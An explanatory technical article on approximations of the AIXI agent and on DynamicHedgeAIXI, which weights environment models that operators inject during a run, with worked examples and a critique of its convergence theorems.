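# Dynamic Knowledge Injection for Approximate AIXI Agents

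## From AIXI to agents with a fixed set of features, 2000 to 2022

In 2000, Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent. A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment, receives observations and numerical rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. AIXI starts without knowing its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives the simpler ones more weight. It adjusts the weights as evidence comes in and plans using the weighted environments. No computer can do this in full, so researchers have built approximations that consider a much smaller set of environment models.

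Those approximations all needed their set of models in advance. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) proposed a setting in which an outside source, such as a human operator, supplies new models while the agent is running.

### AIXI's action rule

Agent and environment take turns. At time $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, which together make up a percept. The full record of actions and percepts so far is the history. Write $x_t$ for the percept at time $t$, and $u=t+H$ for the last step of a plan that looks $H$ steps ahead. AIXI picks its next action by this rule:

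$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{x_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_u}\sum_{x_u}\big[r_t+\dots+r_u\big]\sum_{\rho\in M_U}\rho(x_{1:u}\mid a_{1:u})\,2^{-K(\rho)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The symbol $\rho$ is one environment model, and $\rho(x_{1:u}\mid a_{1:u})$ is the probability it gives to the percepts from the first up to $H$ steps ahead, if the agent takes the actions $a_{1:u}$. The set $M_U$ contains every computable environment, along with some objects that a program can only approximate from below. $K(\rho)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the model, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The factor $2^{-K(\rho)}$ is a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of program length. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now to the horizon $H$.

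The alternating maxima and sums in front are the planning part, known as expectimax. At each future step, the agent assumes it will take the best action available and averages over the percepts that might follow. The "arg max" at the far left returns the first action of the best plan.

Learning happens within the rule's last sum rather than in a separate term, because the percepts there start at time 1 and so include the past. A model that gave a low probability to what happened contributes little to any forecast. This weighting follows Bayes' rule, and the resulting weighted average of models is a Bayesian mixture, usually written $\xi$.

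According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though it does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment. Its behavior therefore depends heavily on the prior. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) recall a "dogmatic" prior under which the agent strongly believes that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. If that policy earns a tolerable reward, AIXI follows it forever and never learns that the belief is false.

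### What a mixture can learn

Hutter proved a bound on how far the forecasts of a mixture can stray from the truth. It needs a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For a true environment $\mu$ and a model $\rho$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over $n$ steps is

$$D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)=\mathbb E_\mu\big[\ln\mu(x_{1:n})-\ln\rho(x_{1:n})\big],$$

where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ percepts, both probabilities take the agent's actions as given, and $\mathbb E_\mu$ is the average over what the true environment produces. In words, the divergence is the average log of how much more probable the truth made the data than the model did. It is zero when the two agree. If the model is wrong by a constant amount at every step, it grows in proportion to $n$.

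Now let $\mathcal M$ be any set of models, with a prior weight $w_0^\rho$ on each, and $\xi$ their mixture. Then for every sequence of actions

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{x_{1:k}}\mu(x_{<k}\mid a_{<k})\big(\mu(x_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)-\xi(x_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)\big)^2\;\le\;\min_{\rho\in\mathcal M}\Big\{\ln\frac1{w_0^\rho}+D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\Big\}.$$

The left side is the expected squared error of the mixture's forecasts, summed over $n$ steps, where $h_{<k}$ is the history before step $k$. The right side is the divergence of the best model in the set from the truth, plus a term for that model's prior weight, which is counted only once.

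*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives the full proof, which has three parts. First, the squared distance between two distributions never exceeds their KL divergence, so the error at each step of the sequence is at most the divergence at that step. Second, these divergences add up to the divergence between $\mu$ and $\xi$ over the whole sequence. Finally, $\xi$ contains every $\rho$ with weight $w_0^\rho$, so it gives any sequence at least $w_0^\rho$ times the probability that $\rho$ gives it. Replacing $\rho$ with $\xi$ therefore adds at most $\ln(1/w_0^\rho)$ to the divergence from $\mu$.

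For AIXI the set contains the truth whenever the truth is computable, the divergence term vanishes, and the right side becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe allows a total squared error of at most 693 over an unlimited future. A finite total means that the errors must die away. (The bound covers forecasts along the actions the agent actually takes, which is why it sits happily beside the dogmatic prior.)

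With a smaller set, the divergence term may grow forever. The bound then no longer limits the error, though the error itself need not grow. A small example shows that the error can nevertheless persist. Suppose the percepts alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and the agent's models are all coins, each giving a 1 the same probability at every step. The best of them is the fair coin. Its divergence from the truth grows by $\ln 2$, about 0.69, per step, while the mixture settles on a forecast of one half and makes a squared error of $(1-\tfrac12)^2+(0-\tfrac12)^2=\tfrac12$ every time. More data would not correct the forecast, because it only makes the agent more certain that the coin is fair. Adding a single feature, "the last percept was 1", would correct it almost at once.

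### MC-AIXI-CTW: a mixture over recent symbols

Early attempts to make AIXI computable kept its generality but were slow. At every step, Hutter's AIXI*tl* runs all programs up to a given length and running time and takes the best output, which is computable but impractical. Veness, Ng and colleagues, whose journal paper appeared in 2011, gave the first tractable approximation. They replaced AIXI's mixture with context tree weighting (CTW) and its planning with Monte Carlo tree search.

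CTW, a data-compression algorithm from the 1990s, predicts a string of bits with a mixture of prediction suffix trees. Each tree branches first on the most recent bit, then on the bit before that, and so on down to a leaf. Some branches may be longer than others and so use more of the past bits. Each leaf holds an estimate of the chance that the next bit is a 1. With $a$ zeros and $b$ ones counted at the leaf so far, the estimate is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, the Krichevsky–Trofimov or KT estimator.

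A mixture over all trees up to depth $D$ looks expensive, but one recursion computes it exactly. CTW keeps a single full tree, with a KT estimator at every node and not only at the leaves. Write $P_{kt}^n$ for the probability that the estimator at node $n$ gave to the bits that passed through it. The weighted probability $P_w^n$ equals $P_{kt}^n$ at the bottom, and everywhere else

$$P_w^n=\tfrac12P_{kt}^n+\tfrac12P_w^{n0}P_w^{n1}.$$

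Half the weight goes to the hypothesis that the tree stops here, and half to the hypothesis that it splits.

Take depth 2 and the string 1001, an example that Veness and colleagues draw. The first two bits, 10, only supply context. The third bit, 0, arrives when the last bit was 0 and the one before it 1. It passes through the root, node 0 and leaf 01 (most recent bit first). The fourth bit, 1, arrives after two zeros and passes through the root, node 0 and leaf 00. So the root and node 0 have each seen "0, 1", for which the KT estimator gives $\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=\tfrac18$. The two leaves have seen one bit each, with probability $\tfrac12$. Node 1 and everything under it have seen nothing, which counts as probability 1. Working upwards:

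- node 0: $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac12\cdot(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12)=\tfrac3{16}$
- root: $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac12\cdot(\tfrac3{16}\cdot1)=\tfrac5{32}$

A longer calculation over all five trees of depth at most 2 gives the same number. Each tree has prior weight $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the length of its code, which uses one bit for each node above the maximum depth and none for nodes at that depth.

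| Tree | Prior weight | Probability of the bits 0, 1 | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| no split | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2/5 |
| splits on the last bit | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/10 |
| splits again after a 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/10 |
| splits again after a 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| splits everywhere | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

The products of prior and probability in the table sum to 5/32. Two bits of evidence have moved weight towards the trees that look two bits back after a 0, because these trees put the conflicting bits in separate leaves. Updating only the nodes on one path from root to leaf for each new bit saves an enormous amount of computation at larger depths, since the work per bit grows with $D$ while the number of trees grows doubly exponentially.

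To turn this into an environment model, Veness and colleagues wrote each percept as a string of bits and gave each bit position its own context tree. The contexts include actions, but the trees do not predict them. The total squared error of the forecasts grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps if the trees are deep enough and the true environment follows fixed rules that depend only on a bounded stretch of recent history.

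Planning needs its own shortcut. With four actions and sixteen possible percepts, an exact expectimax over eight steps has to consider $64^8$ futures, about $2.8\times10^{14}$. Monte Carlo tree search samples futures from the model instead and grows a search tree where the samples look promising. Each round has four phases. The algorithm walks down the existing tree to its edge, adds a node, plays out the remaining steps with random actions, and then updates the average reward at each node it passed. On the way down it picks the action $a$ that maximises

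$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average return so far from action $a$ after history $h$, and $m(\beta-\alpha)$ scales it by the remaining horizon and the range of rewards. $T$ counts visits, and $C$ sets how much the search favours rarely tried actions. With enough samples, the estimates converge to the expectimax values.

The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, matched or beat two earlier general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight small tasks where Veness and colleagues compared them. In one task, the agent must stand up before it can open a door, but can hear the tiger behind the door only while seated. The tree search averaged a reward of 3.97 per step on this task, while a planner that looked one action ahead and then guessed at random averaged −0.97. On a version of Pacman with limited vision and about $10^{60}$ underlying states,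 the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. The most relevant limitation, which Veness and colleagues acknowledged, is that the agent does poorly when no suffix tree of modest depth predicts the environment well. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

Other work has changed how AIXI plans. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which keeps the mixture over environments but adds a second mixture over policies to predict the agent's own future actions. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value under those predictions, so it improves on its predicted behaviour one step at a time without searching for an optimal plan. An approximation of it beat an AIXI approximation in three test environments and tied in two. *A Model-Free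 Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also drops the environment model. Its agent, AIQI, directly predicts the return that will follow each action. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour. They also repair Self-AIXI's convergence proof, which had relied on unjustified assumptions, by adding occasional random actions. However, AIQI may fail to learn an optimal policy from a history that another policy generated, even where AIXI would succeed. The problem of the missing model remains for both agents, since both sets of proofs assume that the right hypothesis is already in the mixture.

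### Φ-AIXI-CTW: a mixture over chosen features

Recent symbols are often the wrong thing to branch on. In a betting game called Jackpot, a bet usually pays off when the number of the current step is a multiple of some number on a hidden list, and the observation is the same at every step. The agent needs to do arithmetic on the length of its history. Veness and colleagues had already suggested, as future work, that the tree could branch on predicates, which are arbitrary yes-or-no functions of the history, and keep the efficient recursion. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) built an agent on this idea, Φ-AIXI-CTW, in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*.

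They write predicates in higher-order logic, where functions can take other functions as inputs, so a few simple parts can combine into many features. For Jackpot, one part counts the steps in the history and another checks whether a number is a multiple of $j$. Chained together, they form a predicate for each $j$. Another family of predicates computes the fraction of the last $n$ steps in which an observation occurred and compares it with a threshold.

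A list of predicates defines a state abstraction, $\phi(h)=(p_1(h),\dots,p_n(h))$, which replaces the whole history with a short string of yes-or-no answers. The agent treats that string as the state and learns to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. It can't use any information that the predicates leave out. In the extreme case, an abstraction maps all histories to one state, which reduces the problem to the earlier coin example.

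The predictions come from Φ-BCTW, a version of CTW in which predicate $i$ sits at depth $i$. The values $p_1(h)$, $p_2(h)$ and so on determine the path of a history $h$ down the tree to a leaf, where a KT estimator predicts one bit of the next state or reward. Further trees, chained to the first, predict the remaining bits. Φ-BCTW keeps CTW's recursion and prior, so it still computes an exact Bayesian mixture.

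Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter put the number of trees in this mixture at $2^{(2^D)}$ for $D$ predicates, which is too high. A tree of depth at most $D$ is either a single leaf or a root with two subtrees of depth at most $D-1$, so the number of trees satisfies $N(D)=N(D-1)^2+1$ with $N(0)=1$. This gives 2, 5, 26 and 677 trees for $D=1$ to $4$ (the 5 are the rows of the table above), while the formula gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The true count is still doubly exponential, growing roughly as $1.5^{(2^D)}$ and reaching about $10^{181}$ for ten predicates. The error doesn't affect the exactness of the mixture or how little computation it takes.

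The fixed order of the predicates is a more practical restriction. If only $p_2$ matters, the tree must still split on $p_1$ first and then learn the effect of $p_2$ twice, once on each side. Useless predicates near the root therefore waste data, so a long list needs more data even though the recursion takes little computation.

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng therefore select features before they build the tree, with a method they call RF-BDD. It looks for predicates that help to predict rewards:

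1. Draw a small random subset of the predicates and use it as a state abstraction.
2. For each possible reward, mark the combinations of state and action in which the odds of that reward exceed a threshold. The threshold has to lie above the reward's overall odds, which are low for a rare reward, so rare but important rewards still count.
3. Write the marks as a binary decision diagram, a compressed decision tree, and delete every node whose two branches lead to the same result. For the function "$x_1$ and $x_3$", the variable $x_2$ disappears.
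4. Give each surviving predicate a vote, repeat with other subsets, and keep the predicates that survive in a large enough share of the subsets they appeared in.

For a task of controlling an epidemic, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng generated 1,489 candidate predicates, and RF-BDD kept between 23 and 34 of them, depending on the run. The same agent failed to improve with features from Random Forest, a standard method, so the selection method clearly matters. RF-BDD also kept a few predicates that test for particular sequences of past actions, which they take as a sign that the method is imperfect. One likely reason is that they drew only 500 subsets of eight candidates. Each candidate therefore appeared in fewer than three subsets on average, and a useless predicate can survive two or three trials by luck.

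A deeper difficulty is that Φ-AIXI-CTW chooses its features at the start and keeps them, a limitation that Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter single out in the later paper. The mixture can learn to ignore some of its features but cannot add new ones. In one of the epidemic runs, the agent kept incurring a penalty to vaccinate people who had already had two doses, although a third did nothing. None of the 1,489 candidate features contained enough information about past vaccinations to isolate the effect. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng expected that better domain knowledge in the initial set would solve the problem, which may well be right. But an operator who noticed the waste during a run had no way to give the agent that knowledge, which its successor, DynamicHedgeAIXI, tries to make possible.

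## How a running agent takes in a new model: the algorithm of 2023

DynamicHedgeAIXI holds several environment models at once and accepts new ones during a run, a setting that Yang-Zhao and colleagues call dynamic knowledge injection. The new models may come from a human operator who writes new predicates, or from a separate training process that submits better models as it finds them. In the vaccination case, the operator might write the predicate "most people have already had two doses". The agent then adds a new Φ-BCTW tree over the new predicates to the models it already has.

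Injection changes only the agent's models. The reward still comes from the environment, so an operator can correct what the agent expects to happen but not what it is trying to achieve. The agent also tests what the operator gives it, because a new model gains weight only by predicting rewards well. The hard part is choosing the model's initial weight, before the agent has seen it predict anything. The agent will ignore a good model for a long time if the weight is too low, and a bad model can displace what the agent has learned if the weight is too high.

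### From Hedge to DynamicHedge

Yang-Zhao and colleagues took their solution from a branch of learning theory called prediction with expert advice. At each step, several predictors, called experts, make forecasts, and a learner combines them into its own forecast. Once the outcome is known, the learner and each expert incur a loss, which is larger for a worse forecast. The learner's regret against an expert is its own total loss minus that expert's total loss. The theory makes no assumptions about where the outcomes come from, so its guarantees hold even if an adversary picks them.

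Hedge is the basic algorithm. It forecasts with a weighted average of the experts, where expert $i$ has the weight

$$w_{t,i}=\nu_i\,e^{-\eta L_{t-1,i}}.$$

Here $\nu_i$ is the starting weight of expert $i$, $L_{t-1,i}$ is its total loss so far, and $\eta$ is a learning rate that sets how strongly losses count. For a suitable class of loss functions, and starting weights that sum to 1, the regret against expert $i$ never exceeds $\frac1\eta\ln\frac1{\nu_i}$. With ten equally weighted experts and $\eta=1$, this bound is about 2.3 for a run of any length.

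The log loss belongs to this class. A predictor that gave probability $p$ to the actual outcome has a loss of $-\ln p$. With $\eta=1$, Hedge multiplies each weight by the probability its expert gave to the outcome, which is Bayes' rule. The regret bound then follows from the last step of the proof for mixtures.

Plain Hedge requires every expert to predict at every step. In 1997, Freund, Schapire and colleagues removed this requirement in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. They called experts that may abstain "specialists", which are "awake" when they predict and "asleep" when they do not. One application was sorting news articles by topic, with specialists that each predict only when a particular word appears. At each step, their algorithm treats the awake specialists as the complete set. It shifts weight among them according to their forecasts and leaves the sleeping specialists'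 weights unchanged.

Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, extended the rule to a wider class of loss functions. In their version, an awake specialist gains weight if its loss is lower than the learner's and loses weight if its loss is higher, while a sleeping specialist keeps its weight. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, describe the same idea as an "abstention trick", in which the learner treats each sleeping specialist as if it had made the learner's own forecast.

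The learner's forecast is itself an average over the specialists, so it appears on both sides of the equation, but the equation has a solution. Suppose the awake specialists hold 60% of the weight and forecast 0.7 on average. The learner's forecast $x$ must then satisfy $x=0.6\times0.7+0.4x$, which gives $x=0.7$. The sleepers do not affect the forecast, and each incurs the learner's loss while it sleeps.

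Mourtada and Maillard used the trick for experts that were unknown at the start. They treat a newcomer as a specialist that has been asleep until now, so it is assigned the learner's total loss $L$ and enters with the weight $\nu e^{-\eta L}$. Their algorithm, GrowingHedge, works without advance knowledge of how many experts will arrive or when. If all starting weights are equal and $M$ experts have arrived, the regret against any of them, counted from its arrival, is at most $\frac1\eta\ln M$. An older method reset all the weights to equal at exponentially increasing intervals, but such resets were unsuitable for the frequent arrivals that Mourtada and Maillard had to handle.

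GrowingHedge never removes a model, so the work per step keeps growing. DynamicHedge, a variant by Yang-Zhao and colleagues, can both add and remove models, but a removed model never returns. The change to the algorithm is small. After each step, DynamicHedge updates the weights of only the remaining models and drops the others from its sums. It takes the schedule of additions and removals as given. In the experiments, each new model replaces the one with the lowest weight.

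DynamicHedge does not help an old model that improves late, so one that has fallen far behind must first make up its accumulated loss. Mourtada and Maillard's GrowingMarkovHedge addresses this case by giving a little weight back to every present expert at each step. Yang-Zhao and colleagues did not adopt it, which makes sense if improvements come mainly from new models.

### One step of DynamicHedgeAIXI

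DynamicHedgeAIXI uses these weights for acting as well as for predicting. A single time step goes as follows:

1. The agent divides each model's weight by the sum of the weights, which gives the model's share $\hat w_{t,i}$.
2. Each model $i$ estimates a value $Q_i(h_{<t},a)$ for every action $a$. This is the total reward the model expects up to the horizon if the agent takes $a$ now and then follows a policy $\pi_i$ that belongs to this model.
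3. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted value, $a_t=\arg\max_a\sum_i\hat w_{t,i}\,Q_i(h_{<t},a)$.
4. The environment returns an observation and a reward $r_t$, and each model applies its own predicates to the longer history to find its new state $s_t^i$.
5. Each model incurs the log loss $\ell_{t,i}=-\ln\rho_i(r_t\mid s_{t-1}^i,a_t,s_t^i)$, where $\rho_i$ is the probability it gives to the reward. The agent's own loss $\ell_t$ is the log loss of the weighted average of these probabilities, and the agent adds it to its running total $L_t$.
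6. Each model that stays has its weight multiplied by $e^{-\eta\ell_{t,i}}$. Each newcomer gets the weight $\nu_i e^{-\eta L_t}$.

In practice, Yang-Zhao and colleagues set the learning rate and all starting weights to 1 and use Monte Carlo tree search to estimate each model's values. They train a new model on the preceding 4,000 steps before adding it, but its entry weight does not depend on how well it would have predicted those steps.

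The loss in step 5 covers only the reward. Yang-Zhao and colleagues see this as a way to avoid "objective mismatch", where an agent prefers a model for its accuracy on details that don't matter for reward. A more basic reason is that models with different predicates have different states, so the probabilities they give to their own next states are not comparable. A model that maps every history to one state would predict that state with certainty, so a loss that included states would favor it.

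### How much weight a newcomer gets

To illustrate how the entry weight works, let $\eta=1$ and let models A and B each start with weight 1. Twice in a row, A assigns the observed reward a probability of 0.8 and B assigns it 0.4. Their weights become $0.8^2=0.64$ and $0.4^2=0.16$.

The agent's own probability for the first reward was the plain average, 0.6. For the second it was $(0.8\times0.8+0.4\times0.4)/1.2=2/3$, because A already had more weight. So $e^{-L}=0.6\times\tfrac23=0.4$. (The agent's regret against A is $\ln(0.64/0.4)=0.47$, within the limit of $\ln2=0.69$.)

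Now a new model C replaces B. It enters at 0.4 and holds a share of $0.4/1.04$, or 38%. Suppose that A gives the next reward a probability of 0.5 and C gives it 0.9. The weights become 0.32 and 0.36, and C leads with 53%. Other entry rules would have given different results:

| Rule for C's entry | C's share on arrival | C's share after one reward |
|---|---|---|
| DynamicHedge: weight 0.4 | 38% | 53% |
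| C inherits B's weight, 0.16 | 20% | 31% |
| All weights reset to equal | 50% | 64% |
| C starts at weight 1, as A and B did | 61% | 74% |

The last two rules do better here only because C happens to be good. A reset discards everything the agent has learned about which older model to trust. Starting at 1 gives a new model far too much weight in a longer run: after 100 rewards that the agent predicted with probability one half, the old weights average about $10^{-30}$, so any new model would get almost all the weight. Inheriting B's weight, as the HedgeAIXI baseline in the experiments does, gives C too little weight, since B's mistakes have lowered the weight it starts with.

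The example follows a general rule. Let $N$ be the number of models the agent has ever seen, including the newcomer, and suppose the departed models stay in the total as sleepers. At each step, the combined weight of the active models is multiplied by the probability that the agent gave to the reward, because that probability is the weighted average of the active models' probabilities. Each sleeper's weight is multiplied by the same factor. With starting weights of 1, the total is always $Ne^{-L}$, and a newcomer with weight $e^{-L}$ holds exactly $1/N$ of it. Removing the departed models from the total can only raise the newcomer's share, so its share among the active models is at least $1/N$. In the example, the total is $0.64+0.16+0.4=1.2=3\times0.4$, so C has one third of it, and 38% once B is removed.

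This result is stronger than the one Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove in their appendix, which guarantees a share of only $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the total number of models in the run. It is close to a remark by Mourtada and Maillard that, under log loss with $\eta=1$, a new model's share in GrowingHedge is its starting weight divided by the sum of all starting weights so far.

A new model's starting weight also has an upper limit. Suppose the agent has $K$ places, all full from the start, and always drops the model with the lowest weight. That model never holds more than $1/K$ of the active weight, so a new model never enters with more than $1/K$. With ten places, the thirtieth model would start with between 3.3% and 10%.

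A good model can recover quickly from such a low starting weight. If the thirtieth model starts at $1/30$ and its loss per step is 0.1 lower than that of the other models combined, it reaches half the total weight in about 34 steps. It would need about 1,000 steps if it had inherited the weight of a model whose total loss was 100 higher than theirs. A useless new model does little damage to the reward forecasts, since a model that enters with 10% of the weight can add at most $-\ln0.9$, or about 0.11, to the agent's total loss compared with leaving its place empty.

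### Is it an exact Bayesian mixture?

Yang-Zhao and colleagues write that their agent maintains an "exact Bayesian mixture" over its changing set of models. This is correct for predicting the next reward when $\eta=1$. Each model's weight is then its entry weight times the probabilities it has assigned to the rewards since it entered, as Bayes' rule requires. The entry weight serves as the prior. Unlike most priors, it depends on what happened before the model entered, but it equals the weight the model would have had if it had been present from the start and had made the agent's own forecasts until it arrived.

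The published equations also show three ways in which this mixture falls short of AIXI's, before planning comes into it.

AIXI updates its models' weights using both observations and rewards. In DynamicHedgeAIXI, each model uses observations to determine its state but is not scored on how well it predicted them. If two models gave the reward the same probability, an observation that contradicts one of them does not change their relative weights. The score also takes the new state as given, so it does not measure how well the model predicted that state. A model whose state records whether the agent has just reached its goal could therefore predict the reward perfectly without being able to predict which actions lead to the goal. It would have a high weight despite its poor value estimates.

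The second problem is that the algorithm, as printed, computes a model's new state from a history that already contains the reward the model is about to be scored on. A predicate such as "the last reward was positive" would reveal part of what the model is supposed to predict. The paper's theoretical analysis avoids this by defining the new state from the observation alone, but some of the predicates for the epidemic task do compare averages of recent rewards. It is unclear how much this affected the experiments.

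The third concerns the learning rate. *Approximating Solomonoff Induction*, a short note prompted partly by the DynamicHedgeAIXI paper, confirms that Hedge with log loss and $\eta=1$ is an exact Bayesian mixture. It adds that a rate of 1 is optimal when the true environment is among the models, but that the rate should decrease over time when the true environment may not be among them. Knowledge injection is meant for agents whose models are inadequate, so a rate of 1 may not give the best predictions, even though it makes the mixture exact.

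### Averaging values is not planning in the mixture

A larger difference from AIXI is how the agent chooses its actions. AIXI makes one plan for the whole mixture, taking into account that it will learn from future percepts and can change course accordingly. DynamicHedgeAIXI plans separately with each model, as if that model were certainly correct, and averages the resulting values.

Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved two facts that make the difference precise. Write $V^p_\rho$ for the value of policy $p$ in environment $\rho$, and $V^*_\rho$ for the value of the best policy there. For a mixture $\xi$ with weights $w_\rho$,

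$$V^p_\xi=\sum_\rho w_\rho V^p_\rho\qquad\text{but}\qquad V^*_\xi\le\sum_\rho w_\rho V^*_\rho.$$

DynamicHedgeAIXI averages each model's value under that model's own best policy, to the extent that its tree searches find those policies. This average is generally higher than the value in the mixture, because no single agent can follow all those policies without knowing which model is right. If all the models used the same policy, the average would exactly equal the value in the mixture.

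The error can change which action the agent chooses, because it can raise the value of some actions more than others. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors. It is behind the left door in model A and the right door in model B, and each model has half the weight. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, opening the other gives -10, and opening either ends the game. The agent can also look behind the doors for a reward of -1, or wait for a reward of 0. It plans two actions ahead.

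| Action now | Value under A | Value under B | Average | Value when planning in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open left | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Open right | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Look | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each model specifies which door is correct, so under each model waiting is worth 10 because the agent can open that door at the next step. The averaging agent therefore waits. It learns nothing by waiting, so the table is the same at the next step and it waits again, forever. An agent that plans in the mixture looks first and then opens the correct door.

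Even looking would not help the averaging agent here, because both models correctly predict the penalty for looking and their weights stay equal whatever the agent sees. The agent would need a single model with a predicate such as "the last look showed the prize on the left", which an operator could supply.

Researchers who study planning with a hidden state call this shortcut QMDP. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) credits it to Littman and colleagues (1995) and says it assumes that all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step. The resulting values are an upper bound on the true ones. If the hidden state is "which model is correct", the action rule of DynamicHedgeAIXI has the same form. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) points out that QMDP reduces uncertainty only incidentally, because it gives no value to gathering information.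 *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) makes the same criticism of a wider family of planners, but notes that they work quite well when informative actions are also rewarding.

The shortcut of averaging the models' values lets DynamicHedgeAIXI plan with each model separately. To plan in the mixture, the agent would have to simulate a future percept and compute its probability under every model. This is a problem because the models predict their own abstract states instead of observations, so rewards are the only part of a percept they all predict.

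The two methods agree when one model holds nearly all the weight. The difference between them can be largest soon after an injection, when a promising new model and an established one both have substantial weight and a well-chosen test could decide between them. The agent may even avoid such a test. For example, if a new model with 5% of the weight wrongly predicts a loss of 200 for some action, the action's average value falls by 10, which may be enough to rule it out. If the new model predicts all other rewards well, it keeps its weight and the agent never discovers the mistake, much as AIXI never does under the dogmatic prior.

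In the experiments, Yang-Zhao and colleagues made the agent take random actions, very often at first and less often as the run went on. These actions sometimes expose a false forecast, but the agent keeps receiving new models as they become rarer.

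## What the performance guarantee proves

Yang-Zhao and colleagues state two theorems about the accuracy of the agent's value estimates. The theorems give an upper limit on the squared difference between the agent's estimate and a reference model's, summed over the steps of a run. The proof, in the appendix of the preprint, has a gap, and a small example violates the limit as stated. A similar limit holds under stricter conditions, but DynamicHedgeAIXI does not meet them.

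### The two theorems

The reference model may change during the run. An admissible sequence has one reference model for each time step. The agent must hold that model at that step, and the sequence may switch only to a model that has just arrived.

Suppose the agent starts with models A and B, and C replaces B at step 4,001. The sequence can stay with A throughout, or switch from A or B to C at step 4,001. It cannot switch from A to C at step 5,000, because C is no longer new, and it can never switch from B to A. Mourtada and Maillard call sequences that follow these rules "sequences of fresh experts". Of the three kinds of changing sequence in their paper, these are the easiest to compete with.

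Write $V_\xi$ for the agent's estimate, which is the weighted average of the values that its models give to their own policies. Write $V_{\mu_t}$ for the value that the reference model at time $t$ gives to its own policy, and $r_{\max}$ for the size of the largest reward. Theorem 2 states that, over $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{h_{<t}\sim\mu}\Big[\big(V_\xi(h_{<t})-V_{\mu_t}(h_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;2H^3r_{\max}^2\ln\frac1{w(\mu)}.$$

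The average $\mathbb E$ is over histories that the reference models generate. The term $w(\mu)$ is the product of the reference models' starting shares, one for each stretch between switches. Each share is a fraction of the total weight of all models in the run, with absent models counted as sleepers.

Theorem 3 replaces the right side with a simpler expression, $4kH^3r_{\max}^2\ln|\bar M|$, where $k$ is the number of switches and $|\bar M|$ is the number of models the agent has seen. Yang-Zhao and colleagues conclude that the estimates converge if $k$ grows more slowly than $T$ and $|\bar M|$ grows more slowly than an exponential of $T$. (The preprint has "converge quickly"; the published version omits "quickly".) But the product $k\ln|\bar M|$ has to grow more slowly than $T$, and even then the theorem guarantees only that the average error vanishes. If an operator supplied a better model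 every 4,000 steps forever, and the reference switched each time, $k$ would grow in proportion to $T$ and the theorem would not imply convergence.

### How the proof works

1. Cut the run at the switches, so that each stretch has a single reference model.
2. Turn the error in value into a KL divergence. Two forecasts of the next $H$ rewards can differ in value by at most $Hr_{\max}$ times the summed absolute difference of their probabilities. Pinsker's inequality says that the square of this sum is at most twice the divergence. The squared error is therefore at most $2H^2r_{\max}^2$ times the divergence of the agent's mixture from the reference model.
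3. Split the divergence of each $H$-step forecast into one-step divergences. Successive forecasts overlap, so each step counts up to $H$ times, which gives the third factor of $H$.
4. Bound the sum of the one-step divergences in a stretch by $\ln(1/\hat w)$, where $\hat w$ is the share of the reference model at the start of the stretch. This follows the pattern of the bound for fixed mixtures.
5. Show that $\hat w$ is at least $1/|\bar M|^2$, so that $\ln(1/\hat w)$ is at most $2\ln|\bar M|$.

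### The size of the bound

The epidemic experiment has a horizon of 10. For an agent that starts with ten models and receives twenty more, the bound in Theorem 3 on total squared error is $4\times10^3\,r_{\max}^2\ln30$, or about $13{,}600\,r_{\max}^2$, per switch. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the squared error at one step is at most $(10\,r_{\max})^2$. The bound therefore permits as much squared error per switch as about 136 steps at that maximum, while model arrivals are 4,000 steps apart.

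The error could also be spread evenly, leaving the agent wrong by 1.8 $r_{\max}$ at each of the 4,000 steps. That is nearly twice the largest single reward and easily enough to change its choice of action. The bound rules out large errors that persist, but it doesn't guarantee good estimates between one arrival and the next.

The allowance is proportional to the horizon but grows only slowly with the number of models. Increasing the number of models from 30 to 300 would raise it from 136 steps to 228.

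### Problems in the proof

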